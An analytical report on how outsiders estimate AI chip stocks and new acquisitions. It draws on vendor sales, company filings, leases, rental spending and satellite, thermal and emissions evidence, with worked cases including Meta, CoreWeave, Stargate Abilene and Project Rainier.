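The gap can be even larger for a single owner. Google owned roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but only 3.42 million were operational. If Google had then stopped buying chips and installed all the ones it had, its working capacity would have risen by 46%. Meta owned 2.31 million H100e, of which 1.72 million were operational, so the same calculation gives a 34% increase.

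An invented example shows how this could mislead an observer. A company buys 100,000 chips every quarter and starts the year with 300,000 running and 100,000 in storage. In the second quarter its new building has no power, so it can't switch on any more chips until the power arrives in the third quarter.

| Quarter | Bought | Switched on | Running at the end | In storage at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
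| First | 100,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Second | 100,000 | 0 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Third | 100,000 | 250,000 | 650,000 | 50,000 |
| Fourth | 100,000 | 100,000 | 750,000 | 50,000 |

The running fleet grows by 63% in the third quarter, although the company buys no more chips than usual. Someone who sees only the site would probably report a huge new purchase. Someone with the sales figures who assumes a constant lag of one quarter would expect 100,000 chips to come online, and might conclude that the company moved the other 150,000 from another site. The company actually acquired all of them from outside, mostly in earlier quarters.

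Applying one average lag to every chip causes another error. Suppose a third of chips start work immediately and the rest wait a year, while cumulative sales grow from 3 million to 9 million over that year. At the end of the year, 5 million chips would be running, which is a third of the 9 million plus two-thirds of the original 3 million. An observer who assumed that every chip waits a year would count only 3 million.

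The mismatch between financial and calendar quarters is a smaller problem. Nvidia's financial quarters end in January, April, July and October, and Epoch AI converts them to calendar quarters by assuming steady sales within each period. This can put part of a large one-month delivery in the wrong quarter, so a gap of a few weeks between a sale and a site opening means little.

### Why cumulative sales are not a stock

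Epoch AI's cumulative totals count all chips sold since its data begin (2022 for Nvidia) and don't subtract retired chips. Chips typically last perhaps three to six years, so some of the earliest may already have been retired.

So far this makes little difference worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that Nvidia sold 147,645 A100s in February and March 2022. Those chips equal about 47,000 H100e, roughly 0.2% of the total sold by the end of 2025.

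A cumulative total that doesn't subtract retired chips is convenient for measuring acquisitions. It rises when an owner buys chips and stays the same when the owner scraps them, so the change over a year equals that year's purchases. However, it can overstate how many chips the owner has today. If the sites counted for a company hold fewer chips than the total, the rest may be in storage, scrapped or in a building that nobody has counted.

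### The chips that Musk redirected from Tesla

The buyer listed in a vendor's order records may not be the company that receives the chips. In June 2024, CNBC reported on internal Nvidia emails about Elon Musk's companies. In a December 2023 memo, Nvidia staff wrote that Musk was redirecting 12,000 H100s from Tesla to his social media company X, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla to X*. In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 H100s that X had ordered for January and June.

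| Batch of 12,000 H100s | Recipient in the original orders | Recipient after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already shipped by December 2023 | Tesla | X |
| Due in January and June 2024 | X | Tesla |

CNBC reported that the change delayed the delivery of more than $500 million of processors to Tesla by months. Musk replied on X that Tesla had nowhere to install the chips yet and would have had to store them. Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk told Nvidia to ship thousands of GPUs reserved for Tesla* quotes him as adding that an extension to Tesla's Texas factory was almost complete and would hold 50,000 H100s. Nvidia declined to comment.

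The press accounts of the memo all trace back to a CNBC report, which US Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Tesla's board also cites, so together they are one source. Musk's reply provides some confirmation, since he explained the decision rather than denying it.

X acquired new chips. This wasn't a reallocation, as the term is used here, because Tesla and X were separate companies and the chips went to X before they had entered Tesla's stock. An observer relying on the orders would have credited the chips to Tesla. If Nvidia delivered the later batch as planned, that mistake would have disappeared by the summer, because each company would have received 12,000 chips either way. An observer who treated all of Musk's companies as one owner would have had the right total throughout.

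In the meantime, the error was large. Musk said in April 2024 that Tesla was operating 35,000 H100s and would have 85,000 by the end of the year, so 12,000 chips equaled about a third of its fleet at the time. Automotive Dive notes that he didn't mention the swap on that month's earnings call.

The case also shows that estimating chip numbers from revenue can be imprecise for a single order. If the $500 million covered only the 12,000 H100s, they cost at least $41,700 each, well above Epoch AI's range of $27,000–35,000 for 2023. An observer who knew only the dollar figure would have used that range to estimate 14,000–18,500 chips. The price may have included servers or other equipment. Such differences average out over billions of dollars of sales, but they can distort an estimate for one delivery.

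Nvidia's staff also doubted Tesla's later plans, writing in another email that a statement by Musk "conflicts with bookings". Electrek (2024) connects this to his claim that Tesla would spend about $10 billion on AI computing that year, while Data Center Dynamics connects it to his remarks on the earnings call. In either case, the orders Nvidia had received didn't support what Musk had said in public, though he could have placed more orders later or moved deliveries between his companies again.

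## Company accounts and securities filings

Outsiders can only estimate from vendors' sales figures how many chips each buyer received. Buyers whose shares trade in the United States file quarterly and annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which give the cost of the buildings, servers and other equipment they own. A server is added to these accounts when the company acquires it, and isn't added again if it later moves to another building, so the accounts can show that a company has acquired something new.

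Accounts and filings are less good at showing what a company acquired, because the figures are in dollars and combine chips with everything else a data centre needs.

### The property and equipment note

A company's balance sheet comes with notes that explain its main figures. The property and equipment note lists long-lived assets by type, at what the company originally paid for them. The total is the gross balance, and it changes in the same way as a stock of chips:

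closing gross balance = opening gross balance + additions − disposals

International accounting standards require companies to publish additions to and disposals of property and equipment. American companies usually publish only the opening and closing balances, so readers have to estimate the additions and disposals. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the first quarter of 2026, contains enough information to do this.

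Meta's gross balance rose by $22.5 billion in the quarter. To find the additions, a reader has to add back the assets that Meta removed from the balance. Meta took out $1.48 billion of data-centre assets that it planned to hand over to a partner. It also retired some equipment, and the depreciation figures show roughly how much. Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over the years of its use. Meta recorded $5.68 billion of depreciation in the quarter, but the running total for assets it still had rose by only $4.17 billion. The other $1.52 billion presumably belonged to assets that Meta had removed. Those assets originally cost at least that much, and more if Meta had not finished depreciating them.

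| Meta, first quarter of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Opening gross balance | 233.73 |
| Additions (estimated) | +25.54 |
| Retirements (estimated) | −1.52 |
| Assets set aside for the partner | −1.48 |
| Closing gross balance | 256.27 |

Meta's cash payments provide a check on the estimate. The company paid $19.0 billion for property and equipment during the quarter. At the end of March it owed suppliers another $16.0 billion for property it had already recorded, up from $9.3 billion in December, according to figures on the filings site edgar.tools. The payments and the $6.7 billion increase in the amount owed add up to $25.7 billion, within 1% of the estimate. Including the growth in leased assets would widen the gap to about 3%.

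The capital expenditure (capex) that companies announce tracks payments, which can come after the equipment arrives. Meta (2026) reported capex of $19.84 billion for the quarter, which is the cash it paid plus $0.84 billion of lease repayments. That is $5.7 billion less than the estimated additions, because Meta hadn't yet paid for much of what it had received. An observer who used capex to date an expansion could assign servers received in March to the next quarter.

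Meta can't have produced these $25.5 billion in additions by moving its own machines around, but the number of chips they include is much less certain. If Meta had spent the whole amount on GB300s at $38,000 each, the low end of Epoch AI's price range, it would have bought about 670,000. The true number must be far lower, because the additions also include buildings. An upper limit can still be useful, because if a company claimed more new chips than it could have bought with the spending in its accounts, some of them would have to be old or rented.

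### Construction in progress

The line for "servers and network assets" in Meta's note rose from $98.0 billion to $106.0 billion in the same quarter. Some of the $7.9 billion increase may be servers that Meta had already recorded under "construction in progress", the line for assets not yet in use. Meta says that line consists mostly of costs for data centres, network infrastructure and servers. When a server enters use, its cost moves from construction in progress to the servers line. This reclassification leaves the total gross balance unchanged.

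Suppose a company has $10 billion of servers in use and another $4 billion waiting for a building. When the building opens, the company moves the $4 billion from construction in progress to the servers line, which rises to $14 billion. Someone who looks only at the servers line will see 40% growth and may report a large purchase, although the company bought no servers that quarter.

Both lines are growing at Meta. Construction in progress rose from $26.8 billion to $50.5 billion during 2025, according to Meta's year-end table, and reached $61.0 billion in March 2026. Meta could therefore put a lot of equipment into service without placing another order. Meta doesn't say how much of the $61 billion is servers and how much is unfinished buildings.

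Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a similar line called "assets not yet in service". A copy of its table at edgar.tools (2026) shows that this line grew from $50.6 billion to $78.6 billion during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned roughly 1.6 million H100e that it wasn't yet running. At GB200 prices those chips would have cost $21–26 billion, so the $78.6 billion could easily include them. But Alphabet gives little detail about servers even once they are in use. It reports that servers and network equipment make up "approximately 60%" of its $203.7 billion of technical infrastructure, and an error of five percentage points in that figure would change their value by $10 billion.

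Depreciation roughly shows when servers start work, because a company generally begins depreciating an asset once it is ready for use. Meta's depreciation on servers and network assets was 67% higher in early 2026 than a year before. Moving servers that were already running wouldn't have caused this. A company can also raise its depreciation by shortening its estimate of how long its servers will last, so a reader has to check whether that estimate has changed.

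### Transfers inside a group

A large company is usually a group of many legal companies, and one of them may sell servers to another. The group's published accounts leave out such sales. Meta, for example, combines the accounts of all the subsidiaries it controls and eliminates the transactions between them. If a Meta subsidiary in Ireland sold $500 million of servers to one in Texas, the group's gross balance would not change, whatever the price. Group accounts are therefore useful for measuring acquisitions, but they don't show when a group relocates servers it already owns.

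The subsidiaries' own accounts may show more. Britain, for example, requires many subsidiaries to publish accounts, and a sale of servers within the group could appear as a disposal in the seller's accounts and an addition in the buyer's. Someone who read only the buyer's accounts would probably mistake the servers for new ones.

The value at which a company records its chips might reveal that they came from an affiliated company. When the same parent or person controls both companies, US accounting rules generally require the receiver to record the assets at their book value in the sender's accounts, which is their cost minus depreciation. Servers that cost $500 million and have lost $200 million to depreciation would be recorded at $300 million, even if an unrelated buyer would have paid $400 million. However, US subsidiaries rarely publish separate accounts, so outsiders can seldom check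 this.

Two companies that share an owner do not necessarily belong to one group. If Tesla had taken delivery of the H100s that Musk redirected and had then sold them to X, Tesla would have recorded a disposal and X an addition, as any other seller and buyer would.

Companies have to disclose significant related-party transactions, meaning deals with their major shareholders, their executives or other companies that these people control. The disclosures appear in a note to the accounts and in the prospectus a company publishes before it sells shares to the public. CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, for example, has a chapter on these transactions. The disclosures are worth checking when one of an owner's companies suddenly has more chips, because they may identify the seller.

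### Leases and joint ventures

Equipment can also change owners on paper without leaving its racks. A finance lease is a rental that resembles a purchase, for instance because the tenant will use the equipment for most of its life. The tenant records the equipment as an asset. Meta's property note includes $8.8 billion of such assets, and another $23.3 billion from ordinary rentals, known as operating leases, appears elsewhere on its balance sheet. If a company takes a finance lease on chips that another company has run for two years, its gross balance rises as if it had bought new ones.

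In a sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment to an investor and rents it back. If the investor gains control of the equipment, the seller removes it from the property note in its accounts. If the seller keeps control, perhaps because it has agreed to buy the equipment back, US rules generally treat the money as a loan and keep the equipment in the note. The company uses the same chips in either case, but its recorded property falls only in the first.

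Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how a joint venture can have this effect. Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80% of the venture and Meta would keep 20%. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, the funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Meta will rent the whole campus once it is complete.

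Meta did not put a value on the land and buildings it handed over, but we can estimate it from the other figures. If $7 billion paid for 80% of the venture, Meta's 20% was worth about $1.75 billion, close to the $1.83 billion at which Meta recorded its stake at the end of 2025. Adding the $3 billion that Meta received gives about $4.8 billion for the land and buildings. Meta thus removed several billion dollars of property from its accounts without physically moving any of it.

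Meta does not combine the venture's accounts with its own. It argues that the venture's most important decisions are about finding later tenants and selling the buildings, and that it doesn't control them. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that this keeps the project's debt off Meta's books. But Meta bears some of the risk. It has guaranteed part of the campus's value and puts its maximum possible loss at $46 billion, including rent and future funding.

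The venture's $27 billion budget covers buildings and power, cooling and network infrastructure. Meta will presumably buy the chips separately, so they should appear in its own accounts. If a venture owned the chips as well, an observer would need the venture's accounts to count them. Meta has since agreed a similar deal with the investment company BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas, in which it will again own 20% and rent the whole site.

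| Event | Company's recorded property | Did it acquire chips? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It buys servers | Rises | Yes |
| Stored servers start work | Same | No, it had them already |
| One subsidiary sells servers to another | Same | No |
| It takes a finance lease on running servers | Rises | It gains the use of existing chips |
| It sells servers and rents them back, and the buyer gains control | Usually falls | No |
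| It puts a building into a venture it doesn't control | Falls | No |
| It rents cloud computing | Usually the same | No, but it can use more |

Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) reports $237.7 billion of binding contracts, mostly for cloud capacity, servers, data centres and consumer hardware. That is nearly as much as the gross balance of all the company's property. Meta doesn't separate the cloud contracts, which may give it the use of existing chips, from its orders for servers. It may also have to buy up to $14.7 billion of other cloud capacity, but it will owe less if the provider sells that capacity to other customers. Counting that capacity as Meta's could therefore include chips that someone else ends up using.

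### CoreWeave's fleet

CoreWeave has disclosed its number of GPUs and its power capacity as well as its spending, so its accounts allow a stricter test. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave added about 44,200 H100s in 2023, against a net increase of 36,000 GPUs. That estimate depends on Epoch's guess that CoreWeave retired half of its 17,000 old GPUs, which can be checked against the growth in CoreWeave's power capacity from 10 megawatts (MW) to 70 MW that year.

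The old GPUs used an average of 588 watts each, which is 10 MW divided by 17,000. Epoch AI allows 1,472 watts for an H100 and its share of the server. If *a* is the number of H100s that CoreWeave added and *r* is the number of old GPUs it retired, then:

*a* − *r* = 36,000

1,472*a* − 588*r* = 60,000,000

CoreWeave's net gain of 36,000 GPUs and 60 MW is consistent with adding about 43,900 H100s and retiring 7,900 old GPUs. Those retirements would be 47% of the old fleet, close to the half that Epoch AI assumed. If CoreWeave had retired none and added only 36,000 H100s, they would have needed just 53 MW.

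The match is encouraging, but it depends on a difference of 7 MW between two rounded numbers. An error of 1 MW changes the estimate of retired GPUs by about 1,100. CoreWeave might also have had spare power, since it counts a data centre in its prospectus once the site receives active power, possibly before all the chips are installed. If the extra 7 MW was spare, CoreWeave may have retired no GPUs and added only 36,000 H100s.

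CoreWeave's spending in 2024 also fits its reported growth. Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* reports that the company spent $8.7 billion on property and equipment, apparently in that year. It added 197,000 GPUs, so it spent about $44,000 per GPU. At Epoch AI's 2024 prices for H100s and H200s, the chips would have cost $4.9–6.3 billion, leaving $2.4–3.8 billion for servers, networking and other equipment.

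In 2025 CoreWeave reported its power capacity every quarter, but not how many GPUs it had. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists more than 850 MW across 43 data centres. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs that year. It divided the added power among chip types in roughly the proportions in which Nvidia sold them, so the estimate is not independent of Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's sales.

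CoreWeave's revenue provides a better check on Epoch AI's estimate of the company's GPU fleet. Epoch AI assumed that H100s and H200s rent for $2 an hour and newer chips for $3, and that customers use 80% of the fleet. On those assumptions, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave earned $5.1 billion. This supports the estimate of how many GPUs were working, but not how many of them were new, because second-hand GPUs would have earned the same rent.

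The estimate for GPUs in storage is less convincing. Epoch AI writes that CoreWeave had 79,000 GPUs waiting for power at the end of 2025. But it puts the deployed fleet at 497,000 and the total at 520,000, which leaves only 23,000 undeployed. The power that CoreWeave was about to switch on would have supported perhaps 26,000–38,000 of the newer chips, so the 79,000 may be a count of H100 equivalents that Epoch AI labelled as GPUs.

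### Testing estimates against capex

Most owners don't disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch AI checks its estimates for Meta and Microsoft against their capital expenditure (capex). It converts each company's estimated share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to dollars and divides the result by the company's total capex. Both companies rely mainly on Nvidia chips, so the ratio should rise as AI takes up more of their spending.

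The ratio grew quickly through 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI first assumed that Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%. Under that assumption the ratio fell, which seemed wrong for a company whose AI spending was growing so fast. With a share of 13–14%, the ratio rose slightly, which is one reason Epoch AI raised its estimate for Meta.

The evidence for that change is fairly weak. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's data-centre revenue was roughly $200 billion in 2025, so an 11% share would be $22 billion and a 13% share $26 billion, or about 31% and 36% of Meta's $72 billion capex. Spending on buildings could explain a difference that small. Meta's construction in progress nearly doubled that year, and if much of the increase was for buildings, the fraction of capex going to Nvidia could really have fallen.

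Epoch AI also worked in the opposite direction, estimating spending on Nvidia from total capex. This gave shares of about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, compared with the 13% and 21% that it uses. Epoch AI considers the results consistent, given how rough the method is. They rule out very different shares but don't help much in choosing between 11% and 13%.

Google and Amazon are harder to test because they also buy chips of their own design, and Amazon's capex includes warehouses. Google's capex was about $18 billion higher than Meta's in 2025. Epoch AI thinks Google's TPU data centres cost considerably more than that difference, which is consistent with Google buying less from Nvidia than Meta did.

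Capex can also show that the reported size of a purchase is too high. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for its campus in Abilene, Texas, but Oracle's total capex was about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. The reported price also looks too high. It works out at $100,000 per GPU, while Epoch AI estimates that complete GB200 racks, including networking, typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU, so 400,000 GPUs should have cost about $20 billion. Epoch AI suggests that the $40 billion may include a later expansion or equipment other than computers. Oracle had not finished installing the 400,000 GPUs by April 2026, so counting them all as new compute in 2025 would have given a figure that was far too high.

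Oracle's capex also raises a question about Epoch AI's estimate of how much Oracle buys from Nvidia. Oracle told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex pays for equipment, because it rents its data centres. Epoch AI raised Oracle's share of Nvidia's revenue from 6% to 7–8% partly for this reason. Even 8% of Nvidia's $200 billion revenue is only $16 billion, less than half of Oracle's capex. Oracle may have bought a lot of other equipment, or it may have bought more from Nvidia than Epoch AI estimates.

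Two companies could buy the same number of chips and report very different capex if one rents its buildings and the other builds them. CoreWeave has agreed to pay $13.5–14.4 billion over sixteen years to rent a site with 393 MW of power, and the rent depends on what the landlord spends on construction, according to a filing at edgar.tools. If Meta built the same site itself, the construction costs would be part of its capex.

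Spending is also hard to convert into compute because chips and prices change. At Epoch AI's prices, $10 billion bought 286,000–370,000 H100s in 2023. The same sum later bought 238,000–303,000 GB200s, with about twice the total computing capacity. Meta (2026) expects capex of $130–145 billion in 2026, roughly double the year before, but its new compute could grow by much more or much less.

Company accounts can prove that a company bought billions of dollars of servers, but they usually can't prove that those servers are the ones in a newly opened building. CoreWeave's 393 MW lease is for "a single site", and Meta's note on the $1.48 billion of assets it set aside doesn't name a location. The assets may be for El Paso, since Meta planned to contribute them to a partner for developing data centres, but the filing alone doesn't establish this.

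### Developers that rent their chips

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, so the note on property and equipment in either company's accounts would omit most of them. In a prospectus, any disclosures about cloud spending, contracts and who owns the machines would be more useful.

Press reports give some figures for spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, while Anthropic spent $2.5 billion and then $6.8 billion. Epoch AI converts such sums to computing capacity by dividing by a rental price:

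H100e = spending per year / (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Spending was growing, so Epoch AI first estimates each company's annual rate of spending at the end of the year. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, that rate was about $3.6 billion. At $1.95 an hour each, that rate would have paid for roughly 209,000 H100e.

For OpenAI, this method can be compared with an estimate from the power capacity that the company disclosed:

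| OpenAI's compute | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From cloud spending | 506,000 H100e | 1.64 million H100e | 3.2-fold |
| From power capacity | 384,000 H100e | 1.74 million H100e | 4.5-fold |

The two methods nearly agree for 2025 but differ by about a third for 2024, so they give very different growth between the two years. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because the spending method needs more assumptions. Spending is also a risky way to compare OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025 but ended the year with around three-quarters as much power capacity, based on OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic may have rented cheaper chips, or most of its growth may have come late in the year.

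Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 provides a little evidence on whether cloud companies bought chips for these developers or gave them existing ones. Nvidia wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from its customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. If so, at least some of OpenAI's rentals led cloud companies to buy new chips, though Nvidia didn't disclose how many.

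## Buildings, power supply and satellite images

Company accounts rarely show where a company put its servers, so observers have to study individual sites directly. A large data centre needs buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and its builder needs permits for much of this. Observers can use this evidence to estimate how much power the computers could draw, then roughly how many chips that power could run. But the chips are indoors, so satellite images can't show whether the owner bought them recently or moved them from another building.

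### What observers look for

Epoch AI keeps a directory of 96 AI data centres, which it estimates account for about 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It recognises them in satellite images by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and the substation that connects them to the grid, a combination that a warehouse of the same size lacks. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), images probably can't distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, so an observer usually needs a document or a company statement as well.

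Air permits are among the most useful documents. American data centres normally need one because their backup diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit lists the number and size of the generators. Owners often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity can indicate its peak demand. This method is becoming less reliable because many of the largest AI sites have backup for much less power than they use. A permit also describes a plan, which the owner may later change.

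Utilities sometimes publish how much power they supply to a site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses the first Colossus site in Memphis as an example. The city's utility had labelled one substation there as 8 megawatts (MW) and a planned one as 150 MW. A third substation looked about as big as the planned one, so the report estimates that it could also supply about 150 MW. The estimate was roughly right, but it wasn't a blind test, since the utility had announced the extra 150 MW five months before the satellite took the image. Its author had also worked on Epoch AI's directory, so the report and the directory aren't fully independent.

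Satellite images can also help check what companies say. Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. An image from 3 April shows that builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 but later moved the opening of the first phase to December 2026.

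### From cooling units to chips

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system limits how many chips a site can run. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to find out how capacity depends on features that are visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans. It then counts the units at a site and calculates:

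IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the peak electrical draw of the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI calculates the power of the whole facility by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by about 1.4 for most others.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 MW using standard conversions, so the model's estimate is within 1% of the permit figure.

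The last step converts power to chips:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking inside each server, and the IT overhead covers the computing equipment outside the servers. An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per GPU. Multiplying this by an IT overhead of 1.14 gives about 1,453 watts. The same calculation gives 2,090 watts for a GB200.

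The cooling step is the least certain. Real capacity could be half or double the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large. Where it could compare the model with another estimate, the predictions were 77% to 118% of that estimate. But it had tuned the model partly on those estimates, so the errors at other sites are probably larger. Overall, it estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site it puts at 100 MW, that means an 80% chance that the real figure is between about 71 and 140 MW.

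Confusing types of cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Cooling estimates have also contributed to public disputes, such as the one over SpaceX's second Colossus site in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

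### Computing capacity per megawatt

The same power supply can support very different amounts of compute. These figures use Epoch AI's estimates of the IT power that each chip needs:

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | H100e in 100 MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 1,453 W | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| Trainium2 | About 871 W | 115,000 | 75,000 |
| GB200, per GPU | 2,090 W | 48,000 | 121,000 |

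A hall full of GB200s has about 76% more computing capacity than a hall full of H100s with the same power, although it holds fewer chips. The gap between GB200s and Chinese chips is larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and 170 MW, or about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,210 for GB200s.

An observer who knows a site's power but not its chips can therefore misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of two or more. When a company doesn't disclose the chips, Epoch AI assumes that the site contains those its owner was buying about three months before it opened. That assumption is sensible for estimating capacity, but it can't help show that the chips are new because it already treats them as new.

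### Stargate Abilene

The campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, is a good place to check the conversion from power to chips. Crusoe, which is developing the campus, reported 103 MW of IT power for each of its eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first four were running by late May 2026, with 412 MW of IT power and 509,000 H100e. At 2,090 watts per GB200, 412 MW supports about 197,000 GPUs, or 499,000 H100e.

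The 2% difference suggests the arithmetic is sound, but it isn't a strong test of the cooling model. Crusoe had already published a power figure and a GPU count, so Epoch AI didn't have to infer everything from images.

The same four buildings need about 590 MW of facility power in total. Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Someone who mistook the 590 MW for IT power would calculate about 714,000 H100e, around 40% too many. This mistake is easy to make because news reports often give a site's power without specifying whether it is facility power or IT power.

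Nearby construction may also be for a different user. OpenAI planned to expand the campus to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Microsoft then became Crusoe's partner for an adjacent 900 MW site.

### Project Rainier in Indiana

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is harder to assess because its buildings have no obvious external cooling units to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on roofs, generators, permits and third-party reports instead. It judged the first seven buildings to be running by June 2025 because their roofs had been complete for more than five months.

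Epoch AI estimated that those seven buildings had 398 MW of IT power. At 871 watts per chip, they would hold about 457,000 Trainium2 chips. In October 2025 the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said about 500,000 were running in Indiana, so the estimate was roughly 9% lower than Amazon's figure.

Four more buildings raised the estimate to 626 MW in December, which converts to about 719,000 chips and 472,000 H100e. Epoch AI's totals are close, at about 700,000 chips and 470,000 H100e, but they are a much weaker check than the statement from AWS. Epoch AI got the figure of 871 watts per chip from its data-centre research, so the conversion partly reverses Epoch AI's calculation.

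Project Rainier is larger than the Indiana site. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic was using a million Trainium2 chips across three states. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* gives nearly 500,000 for the project's data centres across the United States, about as many as the chief executive said were in Indiana alone. An observer who compared the million chips with the Indiana buildings might wrongly conclude that Epoch AI had missed half of them.

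### Telling a running site from a finished one

The Federation of American Scientists points out that satellite images are better for following construction than for finding out whether a building is in use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described the first two buildings at Abilene as probably fully operational on 26 September 2025. Epoch AI later moved the date for Building 2 to 24 December, after a January image showed a finished building where the September one had shown trucks and construction equipment. SynMax, a company that sells satellite and drone analysis, cites an industry database that lists both buildings as running on 31 July. Each building holds about 127,000 H100e, so the choice of date can move a lot of compute from one quarter to another.

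Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but Oracle wrote on 22 April that 200 MW was operational, which is the capacity of two buildings. An observer who counted every finished building would have estimated twice the site's working capacity.

Ordinary images contain some small signs of activity. At Abilene, Epoch AI took many neatly parked cars as a sign that Building 1 was complete, and the smaller number beside Buildings 3 and 4 as a hint that those two weren't yet fully running. It also looks for coloured fringes on cooling fans, which can appear when the blades are moving because some satellites record different colours at slightly different moments. Fringes on a few fans show that the cooling system is on, but not how hard the chips are working.

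Heat is a more direct sign. SatVu (2025) released a thermal satellite image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu, which sells such images, says this one shows which chillers and transformers were active, but gives no estimate of error. The company also advertised "near-real-time" monitoring, but it had no satellite in orbit when it released the image. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from an older satellite whose camera had since failed.

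Drones can get closer than satellites. At Abilene, SynMax used drones to measure raised temperatures across the cooling equipment of the first two buildings, and called this "definitive evidence" of AI work on GB200s. The heat is good evidence that equipment was running, but heat alone can't identify the chips or prove that every rack was in use.

Emissions can show activity at sites that generate their own power. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, studied the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, using a satellite instrument that takes hourly readings over areas of 2 by 4.5 kilometres. They rotated the readings to align the wind direction, averaged them over two weeks and subtracted the pollution that was there before the turbines arrived. To correct the results, they compared their method with monitors at seven American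 power plants and found that its estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78.

Gauld and colleagues first detected emissions from the plant in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kilograms an hour. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kilograms an hour. They seemed to grow more slowly than the number of turbines, which suggests that the operator wasn't running all the turbines. An estimate based on the number of turbines would therefore have overstated the site's power use.

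The method works only for large, dirty sources. The plant's permit for 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls implies emissions of about 47 kilograms an hour, which Gauld and colleagues couldn't have detected. Even with the dirtier turbines, one two-week reading has a random error of about 213 kilograms an hour. At the average emission rate they inferred, roughly 230 MW of turbines would emit that much, so a single reading could easily fail to show a 100 MW hall shutting down.

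Electricity readings from a site's meter would be better, but a utility may not publish them for one customer. A drop in the readings could also mean either that chips were removed or that they were used less. Epoch AI says that data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If a site's use fell from 80% to 60%, its load would drop by a quarter, the same as if the owner had removed a quarter of the chips and all of them had been equally busy.

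### Two opposite errors

A new building can lead an observer to overestimate new compute. Suppose an owner opens a hall with 100 MW of IT power and fills it with 69,000 H100s from an older site. An observer who assumes the hall holds GB200s will report 121,000 H100e of new compute. The site has gained only 69,000 H100e, and the owner's total stock hasn't changed. Even a perfect estimate of the hall's capacity would not reveal that the chips came from an older site.

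An old building can cause the opposite error. If the owner of a 100 MW hall replaces 69,000 H100s with 48,000 GB200s, the site needs no more power, but its computing capacity rises by about 52,000 H100e. The owner has acquired 121,000 H100e. Its total stock rises by that amount if it moves the H100s elsewhere, or by 52,000 if it scraps them. New cooling equipment may show that something has changed, but an observer who uses power to measure growth will probably miss most of it.

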